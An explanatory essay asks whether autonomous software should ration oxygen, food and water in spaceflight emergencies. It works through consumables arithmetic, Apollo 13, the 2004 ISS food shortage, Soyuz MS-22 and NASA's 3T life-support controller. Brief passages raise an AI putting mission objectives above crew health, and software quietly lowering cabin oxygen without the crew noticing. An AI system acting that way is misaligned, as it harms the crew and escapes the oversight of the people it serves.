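# Should autonomous systems allocate oxygen, food and water in spaceflight emergencies?

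## What would an autonomous system be allocating?

A crewed spacecraft carries or makes everything its crew breathes, drinks and eats. Its life-support system supplies breathable air and water, removes the carbon dioxide people exhale, and maintains cabin pressure and temperature. The crew also depends on supplies that are used up during the flight, called consumables: oxygen, water, food and, on some vehicles, chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide. A leak, a broken recycler or a late supply ship can leave the crew with less than it needs. Someone then has to decide how to share what remains, which no AI has yet done for a crew in flight.

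An autonomous system is software that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person's approval. The case for giving such software more control of a spacecraft rests largely on distance. A radio message between Earth and Mars and its reply can take 40 minutes in total, too long for mission control to help in a fast emergency. In her Colorado State University doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) broadly favours AI as an assistant to the crew. But in a section on where not to rely on AI alone, she writes that an automated system may need human interaction when it decides how to distribute oxygen, food and water. Her reasons are that AI lacks moral reasoning and that such a system might put the mission's objectives above the health of individual crew members.

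Anderson is more hopeful in an earlier chapter of the same dissertation, which suggests that if the oxygen generator or the water processor fails, an AI could quickly work out a rationing schedule that keeps the crew safe and healthy. The two passages are compatible only if working out a schedule and deciding who must follow it are separate tasks. How separate these tasks are depends on what the crew is short of.

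### One person, one day

NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018) bases its figures on a standard astronaut weighing 82 kg. Each day, that person uses 0.816 kg of oxygen, 2.5 kg of water and 1.51 kg of food, and exhales 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide. The water is for drinking and rehydrating food, but not washing. The food figure excludes packaging and includes about 0.7 kg of water already in the food. NASA's 2023 technical brief *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* lists the average energy content of a day's food as 3,035 kilocalories.

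A convenient unit for measuring supplies is the person-day, the amount one person uses in one day. Dividing a supply by one person's daily need gives the number of person-days, and dividing that by the number of people gives the number of days it will last. Orion, NASA's capsule for lunar missions, carries about 74 gallons (280 litres) of water, according to SustainSpace's *Life Support in the Artemis Mission*. That is 112 person-days, which four people would drink in 28 days, or sooner in practice because the same tanks serve hygiene and medical needs. *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars* describes one NASA plan for a longer trip, in which a crew of four travels for 850 days, or 3,400 person-days.

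| | One person-day | 3,400 person-days, nothing recycled |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen used | 0.816 kg | 2,774 kg |
| Water used | 2.5 kg | 8,500 kg |
| Food eaten | 1.51 kg | 5,134 kg |
| Carbon dioxide to remove | 1.04 kg | 3,536 kg |

Recycling would avoid the need to launch 8.5 tonnes of drinking water. The space station's equipment turns up to 90% of the fluid it collects back into drinking water, and a Mars ship would have to do at least as well. But how long the stored water lasts then depends on the recycler. If a crew recovers 90% of its water, each person draws the store down by only a quarter of a litre a day, so 100 litres lasts roughly 400 person-days. If the recycler stops, the same 100 litres lasts 40 person-days.

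The person-day is also an average over people whose needs differ considerably. In *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions*, Ewert, Downs and Keener (2021) modelled crew members of several sizes by scaling metabolic rate with body mass to the power 0.75. Their smallest case, a woman at the 5th percentile of body mass, uses 0.57 kg of oxygen a day. Their largest, a very fit man at the 95th percentile, uses 1.02 kg, though they caution that nobody has observed the exercise rate they assume for him. At these rates, 100 kg of oxygen would last her about 175 days and him about 98. Software that counts in standard person-days would assign them equal oxygen use, while software that tracks each person's breathing would assign him nearly twice as much as her. No engineering calculation can settle which method a crew should use to ration oxygen.

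### Air is shared, food and water are not

Food comes in packages and water comes from a dispenser in set increments, so a commander, or a program that controls the dispenser, can give each person a different amount. But everyone breathes the same cabin air, so reducing the oxygen for one person reduces it for everyone.

Cutting one person's oxygen requires separating their air from everyone else's with a mask, a suit or a closed hatch. Each American module of the station holds two portable breathing sets that dispense oxygen. NASA describes a spacesuit as essentially an independent spacecraft with its own life support, and the suit's emergency supply adds 30 to 90 minutes of oxygen. To control one person's oxygen, an autonomous system would have to control hatches and suit valves, or assign the masks.

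Airflow at the sleeping stations is a small exception. Without gravity, warm exhaled air doesn't rise away from the face, so carbon dioxide can collect around a person who stays still unless fans disperse it. Whoever controls the airflow at each station therefore has weak control over the air each person breathes, even in an open cabin.

Oxygen also differs from food in that a crew can save it only by doing less. Ewert and colleagues estimate that the standard astronaut uses 0.37 grams a minute asleep, 0.59 awake and 3.99 during aerobic exercise. Half an hour of exercise takes about 120 grams, a seventh of the day's total. Someone who slept around the clock would use about 0.53 kg a day instead of 0.84, which is close to the lowest use possible and would make ten days of oxygen last almost sixteen. NASA calculates that a crew of seven who each exercise for two hours a day would save 2.184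 kg of the 7.581 kg they use daily if they stopped exercising. But crews need exercise to keep their muscles and hearts in condition on missions of eight days or more.

Carbon dioxide may reach dangerous levels before oxygen runs out. Its level is measured as partial pressure, the part of the air's total pressure that one gas contributes, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Evans (2025), in *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight*, puts carbon dioxide at about 0.3 mmHg on Earth and typically 2.3 to 5.3 on the space station, with a recorded peak of 14.9. Astronauts report symptoms at lower levels than people on the ground do. The limit in NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) is 3 mmHg averaged over an hour. Crews have reported headaches, poor sleep and blurred vision at 3.5, and fatigue and nausea above 4.5.

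Some arithmetic shows why this gas tends to win the race. The body gives off nearly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it takes in, so in a sealed cabin the two partial pressures move at almost the same speed in opposite directions. The margins are very different, however. Oxygen starts at about 159 mmHg, and NASA expects measurable impairment at around 140, a fall of roughly 20. Carbon dioxide has only 12 mmHg to climb between the present limit of 3 and the level of 15 at which the station's flight rules, as they stood in 2010, declared an emergency. (Flight rules are decisions that planners make before a mission about what to do if given conditions arise.)

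Suppose each person has ten cubic metres of air, and both the carbon dioxide removal and the oxygen supply stop. Carbon dioxide then rises by about 1.8 mmHg an hour and reaches 15 mmHg in under seven hours. Oxygen takes about ten hours to fall far enough to cause measurable impairment. Full oxygen tanks wouldn't save this crew, because adding oxygen doesn't remove carbon dioxide. They would need to ration absorber, or time on breathing devices. Under those same 2010 rules, crew members who felt ill at 10 to 15 mmHg were to put on individual devices, and everyone was to leave the affected area if the devices ran out or carbon dioxide stayed above 7.6 mmHg.

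Water can also be converted into oxygen. An oxygen generator of the station's type does this by splitting water, and it needs about 0.92 kg to make one person's daily oxygen. Water kept for drinking can't be used this way, so a system that rationed water without accounting for oxygen could misallocate both.

Each shortage therefore has its own time to effect, the time between a failure and serious harm to the crew. Supercluster, a spaceflight news outlet, quotes the usual rule of thumb that a person can survive about three minutes without oxygen, three days without water and three weeks without food. The rule is crude, since the air already in a cabin can last for hours, but the order is right. That order affects how much of the decision a person can keep, as discussed later.

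### Three decisions under one word

"Allocate" can mean three different things, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about AI and life support. Anderson's survey of astronauts, for example, combined cabin temperature, pressure and the rationing of food and water in a single scenario.

Regulation means keeping shared conditions within safe limits for everyone. Besides the carbon dioxide limit, NASA's limits include a total pressure between 34.5 and 103 kilopascals and a temperature between 18 and 27°C. A controller that opens a valve when oxygen dips is regulating. It mostly can't favour one person over another, because everyone shares one cabin, but it can still trade the crew's health for something else, such as power. NASA notes self-reports of missed procedure steps at 2.7 to 3 mmHg of carbon dioxide, which is within the present limit. Software that let the level sit at 3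 mmHg to save power would therefore make everyone slightly worse at their work, so Anderson's worry applies here too, in a mild form.

Rationing means dividing a short supply so that everyone can still survive on less. Lethal scarcity is a shortage in which the supply cannot keep everyone alive, so that any division costs a life. For a store that the crew can divide, the boundary between them is easy to write down. Let $S$ be the store, $n$ the number of people, $T$ the days until repair, resupply or landing, $r$ the normal daily need and $m$ the least a person can survive on. Then:

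- if $S \ge nrT$, there is no shortage;
- if $nmT \le S < nrT$, the crew can ration and all survive;
- if $S < nmT$, the shortage is lethal, and the store can support at most $S/(mT)$ people, rounded down.

Suppose four people have 150 litres of water and must wait 20 days for a repair. At the normal 2.5 litres per person per day they would need 200 litres, so they each get 1.875 litres a day, which leaves them thirsty but alive. If the repair takes 40 days, equal shares drop to 0.94 litres a day. If the survival minimum were one litre a day (an illustrative figure, since the real minimum varies with body, heat and work), the water would support only three of them.

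Only the estimate of $T$ changed between those two cases; the water supply was the same. This seems to me a problem for any plan to let software ration supplies but not choose who lives, because the software has to distinguish between the two, and it can do so only as well as it can predict a repair. If a schedule gives a sick crew member a little less today based on a forecast of 20 days, and the forecast is wrong, that reduction may turn out to be lethal.

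An act of regulation can also be a lethal choice. Closing the hatch on a leaking compartment maintains pressure for everyone outside it. This is ordinary regulation unless someone is still inside, in which case closing the hatch could kill them.

When the crew shares air, doing nothing also amounts to giving everyone an equal share, and below the threshold that can mean the whole crew dies at about the same time.

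### How much of the decision the software holds

The question also depends on how much an "autonomous system" would be allowed to do. Four degrees of automation are enough to distinguish the cases, and the water shortage can illustrate each one. Software that *advises* calculates possible schedules but does not adjust the dispenser. Software that *acts after approval* prepares a schedule and applies it once a person agrees, which engineers call keeping a human in the loop. Software that *acts unless vetoed* announces the schedule and applies it after a set interval if nobody objects. Software that *acts alone* changes the ration and may or may not report the change.

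Anderson's examples fall at different points on this scale. For a debris-avoidance manoeuvre that might add months to the voyage, she would have the system present several options with their risks and let the crew choose. If a navigation sensor is damaged, she would let the AI exclude its readings from the calculation at once and notify the ground. She also holds that the crew must always be able to manually stop or replace an action the software has chosen.

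A system at any of the four degrees can have an override, so we learn less than we might expect from knowing that it has one. An override helps only if someone notices the action and understands it before the harm is done. A wrong food ration leaves days for that, but a wrongly closed hatch may leave only minutes. A veto also depends on someone noticing in time. NASA's model schedule gives each crew member eight and a half hours of sleep, and if a one-hour veto window opens while everyone is asleep, the system is in effect acting alone.

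How quickly a shortage becomes dangerous also limits who can approve an allocation. Near Mars, at the longest delay, getting approval from Earth takes 40 minutes of signal travel plus the time needed to decide. That delay doesn't matter for food and hardly matters for water. A hull puncture leaves too little time to consult mission control, so the choice falls to whoever is awake on board or to the software.

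## Who decided when crews ran short?

People have decided how to allocate supplies in every shortage so far, and most of those people were on the ground. Apollo 13 ran short of water, power and carbon dioxide absorber in 1970. The International Space Station ran short of food in 2004, and in December 2022 a coolant leak left three people there without a safe ride home. None of these crews faced lethal scarcity, although for a few hours in 1970 it appeared from the numbers that Apollo 13's crew did.

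### Apollo 13 had oxygen to spare

Apollo 13 was on its way to the Moon when it lost the oxygen in its service module, the equipment section attached to the crew's capsule. The module's fuel cells combined oxygen with hydrogen to make electricity and water, so the crew lost its main source of oxygen, power and water, according to NASA's *Mission Director's Summary Report, Apollo 13* (1970). James Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise shut down the capsule and moved into the lunar module, a lander with its own batteries and tanks. It was designed to support two people for 48 hours, but according to The Planetary Society it had to keep three alive for nearly 90.

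Oxygen turned out to be the crew's smallest problem. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, Lovell recalls that Haise used figures from earlier lunar modules to calculate their supply and found they had enough. When the crew cast off the lunar module just before re-entry, it still held 28.5 pounds (13 kg) of oxygen, enough for three astronauts for another five days at the standard rate of use.

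Water was scarcer, and the lunar module used most of it to cool its electronics, so every device left on drained the water tanks as well as the batteries. The flight directors, who ran mission control in shifts, recorded the changing forecasts in NASA's *Mission Operations Report Apollo 13* (1970). All times below are in hours since launch.

| Time of forecast | Water runs out | Battery power runs out | Oxygen runs out |
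|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94 | 127 | – |
| 63 | 138 | 142 | 233 |
| 84 | 153 | 204 | 257 |
| 96 | 165 | 207 | 252 |
| 114 | 163 | 169 | 247 |

At hour 60, controllers expected the trip home to last until about hour 152 but the water to run out 58 hours earlier, at about hour 94. By hour 96, they expected the same supply to last 71 hours longer than first forecast, until about hour 165. The first forecast used measurements taken while the lunar module was still cooling down its whole coolant loop, which inflated the rate of water use. The crew then switched off almost everything. The current fell from 35 amps to about 12, and water use settled at 3 pounds (1.4 litres) an hour.

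A program that extrapolated the consumption rate at hour 60 would have classified the shortage as lethal. The controllers responded to the same rate by looking for equipment to turn off. They had a head start because engineers had studied, before the mission, how to run both spacecraft on low power. According to the flight directors, an even lower power setting was available, but the crew never had to use it.

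Even if the forecast of a fatal water shortage on Apollo 13 had been correct, it would not have forced a choice between people, because machines used most of the water. Cooling took about 33 litres a day, while three men drinking the recommended amount would have used about 8, so having one man fewer would have saved less than a tenth of the total. The formula for how many people a store can support, $S/(mT)$, does not fit this case because it assumes that people use the supply.

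### The length of the trip was a choice

In the water example of the previous section, the number of days until repair was something to predict. Apollo 13's controllers could change it by firing an engine. At hour 69 the managers met to choose a route home, and the flight directors listed what was on offer:

- The service module's engine could bring the crew down at hour 118. Everyone rejected this, because nobody knew whether the damaged module would hold together.
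- Casting off the service module and burning the lander's engine almost dry would also mean landing at hour 118. It would expose the capsule's heat shield to the cold for many hours and leave little propellant for corrections.
- Burning the engine almost dry with the service module still attached would mean an Atlantic landing at hour 133. The crew already had instructions for this in case they lost contact with Earth and were using supplies too fast.
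- Skipping the large burn would mean landing in the Indian Ocean at about hour 153, with supplies nearly gone and few recovery ships nearby.

On Apollo 13, Mission Control chose a moderate burn and a Pacific landing at hour 142. This plan saved ten hours of water and power and kept propellant in reserve.

Software could have produced that comparison in seconds, with the water, power and propellant left at the end of each route, and updated it continuously. In the lunar module team's table of consumables, the figures calculated in flight start only at about hour 84, and NASA's engineers filled in the earlier ones after the mission. Automatic accounting would have helped most on the first day after the accident, when the forecasts were at their worst. But nobody had measured what a long cold soak does to a heat shield or how strong a ruptured service module is, so someone had to decide how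 much thirst and cold was worth enduring to avoid risks no one could quantify.

On Apollo 13, the flight director in Houston decided. Apollo flight directors could take any action necessary for crew safety and mission success. The crew's role was to agree. Controllers read the plan to Haise about 71 hours into the flight, and he concurred and said he would brief Lovell, his commander, when Lovell woke up.

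### The crew drank less than the doctor ordered

The crew had more say over their own water. They asked Houston several times whether to ration drinking water and leave the excess for cooling. The flight surgeon told them to drink 6 pounds (2.7 litres) each per day, close to NASA's present standard of 2.5 litres. He wrote afterwards that they did not drink enough. According to Spacelog's transcript, one of them said over the radio that he would hate to run out of water on the last day.

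It is uncertain how little the crew drank. NASA's safety office puts the ration at six ounces (about 0.18 litres) a day each and calls this a fifth of normal intake, but a fifth of the amount the surgeon advised would be three times as much. According to the corrected pages of NASA's mission report, the crew carried about 14 pounds of water from the capsule to the lunar module in juice bags, for drinking and preparing food. That is about 0.7 litres a day each over the 69 hours until the capsule's tank ran dry. The six-ounce figure may describe only the worst days, or leave out water used in food. On either figure, the men got less than a third of what the surgeon advised.

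The Apollo 13 crew didn't need to drink so little. About five hours before they left the lunar module, it still held 25 litres of water, and cooling would need only about 9. The rest would have given all three men a full drinking ration for well over a day. The crew were saving water in case something else failed, which was sensible after an oxygen tank had burst, but the surgeon had considered the same shortage and told them to drink.

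Mission control didn't know how far the crew had departed from the advice. At about hour 97, a controller calculated that the capsule's drinking water had run out, assuming each man was drinking his 6 pounds. The crew reported the tank empty at hour 125. Houston had asked Haise to estimate how much they were using, but with a meter on the dispenser, controllers would have noticed the discrepancy within hours. Controllers also misunderstood what the crew was doing with urine. They had approved a way to dump it overboard and assumed the crew was using it, but the crew was storing the urine on board. The flight directors later wrote that they should have reopened the question when Haise asked about storage containers.

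The burden on the crew was uneven, although nobody assigned unequal rations. The surgeon estimated that after the accident Lovell, the commander, slept 11 hours, Swigert 13 and Haise 18. The Planetary Society reports that they lost 14, 11 and 6.5 pounds respectively over the six-day flight. Planners tried to send whoever had been awake longest to bed, but they couldn't tell who was awake because usually only one man was on the radio, and it always seemed to be Lovell.

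Cold was part of the reason. With the heaters off, the capsule cooled to about 3°C and the lunar module to 11°C. By hour 133, forecasts showed enough spare water and power that controllers allocated some of the reserve to turning the lunar module's systems back on early, partly to warm the crew so they could rest.

### A doctor relaxed the carbon dioxide limit

By hour 63 controllers were more worried about carbon dioxide than about oxygen. The lunar module didn't have enough of the lithium hydroxide canisters that absorbed the gas. The capsule had more, but they were square and the lunar module's openings were round. The crew would usually change canisters when carbon dioxide reached 7.6 mmHg. While engineers in Houston worked on an adapter, the surgeon recommended letting it rise to 15 mmHg, which later became the space station's emergency level.

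His reasons were that nobody knew how long the adapter would take, that the symptoms of too much carbon dioxide are well known, and that the crew's heart and breathing data would give a warning if the carbon dioxide sensor was wrong. But controllers later gave up the heart and breathing data to improve the radio link, and Lovell had already taken off his medical sensors.

The gamble worked, with carbon dioxide above 7.6 mmHg for only four hours and below 1 mmHg once the crew had fitted the capsule's canisters. All three men shared the exposure. A controller programmed to hold the normal limit would have prompted a canister change sooner, and one allowed to relax the limit would have needed a way to detect when the surgeon's reasons no longer applied.

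### Nobody had counted the station's food

The space station's shortage developed over weeks and began with a bookkeeping failure. NASA grounded its shuttles after *Columbia* broke up in February 2003. Russian Progress freighters, which carry about a third as much as a shuttle, then had to bring all the supplies. The station's partners cut the crew from three people to two and agreed on what to do if stores ran low. *Weight Watchers* (Kelly, 2004) gives the fullest account of this 45-day rule. Managers were to start planning an evacuation about a month before food, water or breathable air fell to 45 days' supply. The crew was to leave if any of them fell below 30 days, so that there would be supplies left when astronauts returned to the station.

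The rule was somewhat flexible from the start. Before the crew's launch, NASA's station manager, Bill Gerstenmaier, told reporters that the 45-day threshold was not a "hard, black and white constraint" (Malik, 2004, *Oxygen, Food a Prime Concern for Next ISS Crew*). He already expected food and oxygen to be a little tight by Christmas.

Leroy Chiao and Salizhan Sharipov arrived at the station on 16 October 2004. The crew they replaced, Gennady Padalka and Mike Fincke, had found their own food monotonous and got permission to eat some of their successors' food. Chiao later said in CBS News' *Astronauts Describe Food Cutbacks* that they did not actively report what they took. Controllers therefore believed the station held more food than it did.

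The shortage had other causes too. Progress was a month late, and earlier freighters had carried less food to make room for spare parts. Kelly also reports that crews were eating about 25% more than engineers had predicted. A copy of NASA's daily report for 8 December on NASA Watch suggests one reason. It gives a Russian institute's recommended intake as 2,200 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, depending on how much fruit and juice the crew has, but says astronauts were eating about 3,000. If planners had used a figure near 2,400, actual intake would have exceeded it by about a quarter. According to AP, Chiao had warned mission control that he and Sharipov were eating a lot to keep their weight up.

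Meals came in pouches scattered around the station, so the crew couldn't see the shortage. Controllers asked for three food counts, and managers understood how little was left only after the third, Gerstenmaier said in CBS News' *Space Station Running Low On Food*. The crew had started on the 45-day reserve in mid-November 2004, and no one on the ground had realised. On 3 December NASA announced that a count had confirmed there was enough food to last until the next freighter, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Space Station Status Report 3 December 2004* (2004). Six days later it announced a diet and a possible evacuation. Both announcements were accurate, because the food would last until the freighter was due at Christmas, but only 7 to 14 days longer.

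### Half rations or ten per cent?

Accounts of the size of the food cut vary widely. Before the freighter came, NASA said the men were cutting 5 to 10% from about 3,000 kilocalories a day. Chiao afterwards put the cut at 10 to 15%, according to Voice of America's McAlary. Kelly calculated that the cut could be 30% or more of what crews had recently been eating. Sharipov told a newspaper in Kyrgyzstan that controllers had halved their rations, according to UPI's *Expedition 10 Crew Cut To Half Rations On Space Station* (2004).

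Chiao said that he and Sharipov went on half rations by halving their "real food", meaning meat, potatoes and vegetables, and making up much of the missing energy with leftover desserts and sweets. Their calorie intake therefore fell by far less than half.

The remaining figures partly conflict. NASA measured its 10% cut from 3,000 kilocalories, which was what crews actually ate. If it had measured the cut from the predicted intake, someone who had been eating 25% more than predicted would have lost 28% of their food, which is close to Kelly's estimate.

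The men's weight loss gives a rough estimate of the cut. A pound of body fat stores about 3,500 kilocalories, so a cut of 300 a day for five weeks should lead to a loss of about 3 pounds each. In an interview with JAXA, the Japanese space agency, Chiao said that he and Sharipov lost about 10 pounds in five to six weeks. If he meant 10 pounds each, they were short by about 900 kilocalories a day, which supports Kelly. If he meant 10 pounds between them, the shortfall was about 15%, the top of the range he gave McAlary. Either reading suggests a larger cut than NASA announced, but the evidence isn't conclusive because weight loss also includes water and muscle.

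The accounts also disagree on when the diet began. Chiao told JAXA that the first instruction to eat less came by mid-November, but NASA announced in December that the restricted diet had begun the week before.

### Managers let the stores fall below the line

Station managers on the ground ordered the cut, and flight surgeons approved it. The crew could not save part of a meal package, so they skipped whole packages and could choose which ones. The two men ate from the same stock and both cut back, and the question of who should get less never arose in public.

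The harder decision was whether the crew should stay. If 7 to 14 days of food would remain at Christmas, then the station held 23 to 30 days' worth on 9 December, when NASA announced the diet. That was at or below the 30-day limit at which the agreed policy called for the crew to leave. Managers kept them there anyway and prepared for evacuation in case the freighter failed. Software with authority to apply the limit would have followed the policy and sent the crew home before Christmas, abandoning the station when, in hindsight, they could have stayed.

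The managers' decision relied on the Soyuz capsule docked to the station. Chiao and Sharipov could have powered down the computers, closed the hatches and flown home in it, so they risked leaving the station empty, with little food for the next crew, rather than starving. Nobody could say exactly when the food would run out. UPI reported that Russian media expected an evacuation on 30 December if the delivery failed. NASA's estimate implied a date in the first week or so of January, while Chiao thought they could have held out until mid-January.

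Gerstenmaier also refused to swap 12 pounds (5.4 kg) of science equipment on the freighter for more food, as Malik (2004) describes in *ISS Crew Counts Calories as Food Supply Runs Low*. He wanted the crew to have work to do, not only to survive. Little was at stake, since 5.4 kg is less than two days' food for two people, but he still had to judge how much food an experiment was worth, and he could not have worked that out from a food inventory.

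Progress launched on 23 December and docked on the evening of 25 December, Houston time. It brought enough food for 112 days, according to Malik's *With Fresh Supplies Aboard, ISS Crew Looks Toward the New Year* (2004).

Better software would have helped most with tracking the food. A scanner that logged each package as someone opened it would have revealed both the borrowed food and the higher appetites while Padalka and Fincke were still aboard. Chiao was filling in a weekly computer questionnaire about his diet, so there was a medical record of his meals, but nobody could account for the food in the pantry. A rationing program working from the official inventory would have made the same mistake as the controllers unless someone had counted the pouches.

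### A seat home from Soyuz MS-22

On 14 December 2022 the Soyuz MS-22 capsule, docked to the International Space Station, began spraying coolant into space. Controllers saw the leak on camera and in the falling pressure of the cooling system. Sergey Prokopyev, Dmitri Petelin and Frank Rubio had arrived in the capsule and expected to return in it. They had plenty of air, food and water on the station but no safe way to leave. Station crews can normally go home early, as Crew-11 did in January 2026 because one member had a medical problem, but the only capsule assigned to these three could no longer cool itself properly.

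In January, the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, decided that MS-22 was unfit for a normal return and should carry people only in an emergency. It would send up an empty replacement, Soyuz MS-23. Until then, NASA and its partners had to decide who would use which craft in a sudden evacuation. A SpaceX Dragon capsule was also docked at the station, but its four seats were for its own crew. On 17 January the crew moved Rubio's seat liner, moulded to his body, from the Soyuz to the Dragon's cargo area.

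NASA's reason for the move was to keep the Soyuz cabin cooler. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, so taking one person out removed a third of the crew's body heat and would have made the descent cooler for Prokopyev and Petelin. Rubio would have returned in the Dragon, which had working cooling, but he would have ridden where cargo normally goes, and the Dragon's crew would have had an extra passenger.

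Software could have modelled the Soyuz's temperature and humidity with one, two or three people aboard and compared the possible seating plans. Deciding how much risk to add to a healthy capsule to reduce the risk in a damaged one required judgement, as did asking the three crew members to stay. MS-23 docked in late February and took them home in September, after a mission of 371 days instead of about six months.

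The shortage never became lethal because the station remained habitable. But in the five weeks before managers moved the seat to the second capsule, a fire or a serious air leak could have forced all three crew members into the damaged Soyuz. If its cabin could have kept two people alive but not three, someone would have had to choose between overloading it and leaving a person behind. Moving the seat reduced that danger before an emergency occurred.

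## What can software already do with life support?

Software aboard the space station could shut valves and stop fans without anyone's approval while managers were deciding which capsule Frank Rubio would ride home in. On the scale in the first section, this software acts alone. But it acts on whole modules, and the crew decides where each person goes and who wears a mask. In ground tests and simulations, software has gone further and divided limited oxygen and water between competing uses.

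### After a leak or a fire

*Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025) describes how the station responds to a loss of air. The computers sound the emergency alarm when pressure has dropped by a set amount and is still falling faster than a set rate. NASA classes a leak of 0.87 mmHg a minute or more as rapid. The software then commands every valve that leads overboard to close, in case one is leaking. It turns off the fans so that the crew may hear escaping air and can use a flexible screen that shows which way air is moving through a hatch. It also stops automatic releases of gas into the cabin, which would hide the true leak rate, and powers down equipment that low pressure could damage.

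The computers also work out the reserve time, which is how long the crew has until pressure reaches 490 mmHg and critical equipment stops working. If $P$ is the present pressure and $R$ is the rate at which it is falling, the reserve time is

$$T = \frac{P}{R}\,\ln\frac{P}{490}$$

The logarithm accounts for the leak slowing as the pressure drops. A cabin at 760 mmHg losing 10 mmHg a minute has a reserve time of about 33 minutes. The crew must retreat to a safe place and close the hatch when ten minutes remain, so they have about 23 minutes to find the leak. Each time they shut off part of the station, the leak draws on a smaller volume and pressure there falls faster, so they recalculate the reserve time.

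People do the rest. They gather at a meeting point and check that everyone is there. This head count is the station's safeguard against closing a hatch on someone still inside, the danger raised in the first section. They then push hatches nearly shut one by one to feel which side is losing air, and never close a hatch between a crew member and the capsule that would take that person home. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) explains that the crew leads the response and must be able to complete it without mission control or the computers. Astronauts therefore practise calculating the reserve time with a pressure gauge, a watch and printed charts.

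Software and people divide the response to smoke in a similar way. On the American side of the station, a detector's reading must exceed its threshold three times in a row before the software declares a fire. The software then stops the ventilation, closes the air valves between modules and halts the oxygen supply. If the smoke comes from an equipment rack, it also cuts that rack's power. The equipment stays off until the crew or ground controllers turn it back on. The crew finds the fire, chooses an extinguisher and decides when to put on masks. The station's commander decides whether to evacuate, consulting mission control if possible.

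The software can halt the oxygen supply for an hour without depriving anyone, because the station holds so much air. By 2011 it had 899 cubic metres, or about 128 for each member of a crew of seven. At the rates of use in the first section, oxygen would take about five days to fall far enough to cause measurable impairment, provided the air kept mixing. Stopping the fans would cause problems sooner, because exhaled carbon dioxide would build up.

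In a leak, the crew of NASA's Orion capsule would have far less time and fewer ways to escape. According to Tobias and McMillan, Orion has about 2% of the station's volume, no compartment that the crew can seal off and no quick way back to Earth. A hole that lowered the station's pressure by 0.87 mmHg a minute would give its crew more than six hours before the pressure reached the minimum. The same hole would lower Orion's pressure about fifty times as fast. If the starting and minimum pressures were the same, Orion's crew would have less than eight minutes, which leaves little time for a person to approve each step. Companies are designing new stations to replace the present one, which NASA plans to retire by 2030, and Chen and colleagues wrote their account to guide that work.

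### NASA wanted a central controller

None of these automatic responses rations anything. Rationing oxygen, water and power together would require what engineers call supervisory control, in which a central computer adjusts the targets of the separate air, water and power systems to get the best overall result.

NASA expected the space station to have such a controller but found it infeasible while designing the life-support system in the early 1990s (Jones, 2019, *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*). The original 2004 specification for the station's water recycler required software that could detect, locate and recover from faults, but NASA dropped the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to meet. Once the equipment was in orbit and breaking down, NASA focused on making each machine more reliable.

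Jones concludes that life-support control had not significantly improved by 2019, despite many attempts to apply AI. He attributes this partly to scale, since carmakers can refine their automation over many models and tens of millions of vehicles, while NASA has had one working system, in a hard-to-reach place.

### Oxygen for breathing and for burning

The best evidence from a real crew comes from a test on the ground, Phase III of the Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Program. In 1997, four people lived for 91 days in a closed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Machines recycled the air for three of them, and wheat in a separate chamber produced enough oxygen for the fourth. Software moved the gases itself. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes a 1995 forerunner in which one man spent 15 days in an airlock connected to a chamber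 of wheat. The software in that test only monitored the crop's climate and nutrients and gave warnings.

The crew breathed some of the oxygen from the wheat, and an incinerator used the rest to burn their solid waste, every four days for parts of the test. Incineration consumes oxygen much faster than people do (Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*), so the system had to build up a store before each burn. The burns also released carbon dioxide, which the wheat turned back into oxygen.

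The software that managed these transfers was called 3T, for its three tiers. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues (2002), in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, explain the division of work:

- The bottom tier is a collection of small programs called skills, which read sensors and operate hardware. In a later version for recycling water, for example, one skill turned a valve and another waited for a sensor to confirm that it had moved.
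- The middle tier, the sequencer, holds a library of procedures. It breaks each task into steps and picks the procedure that suits current conditions.
- The top tier, the planner, starts from goals that people have set and works out which tasks to do and when. In 1997 it scheduled burns, planting and harvests around the daily movement of gases.

*Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization* (Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues, 1998) reports that the 3T software managed the limited oxygen and chose among control strategies automatically. Before a burn, its planner changed the target gas levels in the airlock that supplied the incinerator's air. To provide the wheat with carbon dioxide, the software selected the best source available at the time from the incinerator's exhaust, gas removed from the crew's air, and a pressurised bottle.

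*Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes how 3T's tiers also handled failure. A skill that failed to reach its target reported this to the sequencer, which tried another procedure. If every procedure failed, the sequencer put the equipment into a safe state, and the planner could draw up a new plan. In a shortage, though, a state that is safe for the equipment may not be safe for the crew. For example, switching off a pump to protect it could cut off water that the crew needs.

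The controller can also free oxygen for burning rubbish by slightly lowering the target oxygen level in the living quarters and storing the difference. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso list this among the general options for such systems. In a hypothetical cabin of 100 cubic metres, lowering oxygen by 5 mmHg would free about 0.87 kg, slightly more than one person uses in a day. The crew would stay above the level at which NASA expects measurable impairment, but they would lose about a quarter of their margin. Software could make this change without breaking any safety limit, and the crew might not notice.

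### What the engineers still had to do

The 3T software ran from 6 October to 19 December 1997. In earlier tests, engineers had watched the controls for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With 3T, they typically spent six to eight hours a week at the console, plus six hours for each burn and three for each planting and harvest. With burns every four days, the weekly total was roughly 17 to 19 hours, about a sixth of the earlier figure.

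*Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 1998) calls this way of working management by exception. The exceptions included broken computers, network faults and lost data. When the wheat lost nutrients and part of the crop died, people planted more and adjusted the nutrients by hand. They also calibrated sensors, and adjusted the control strategies throughout the test because nobody had run such a system for that long.

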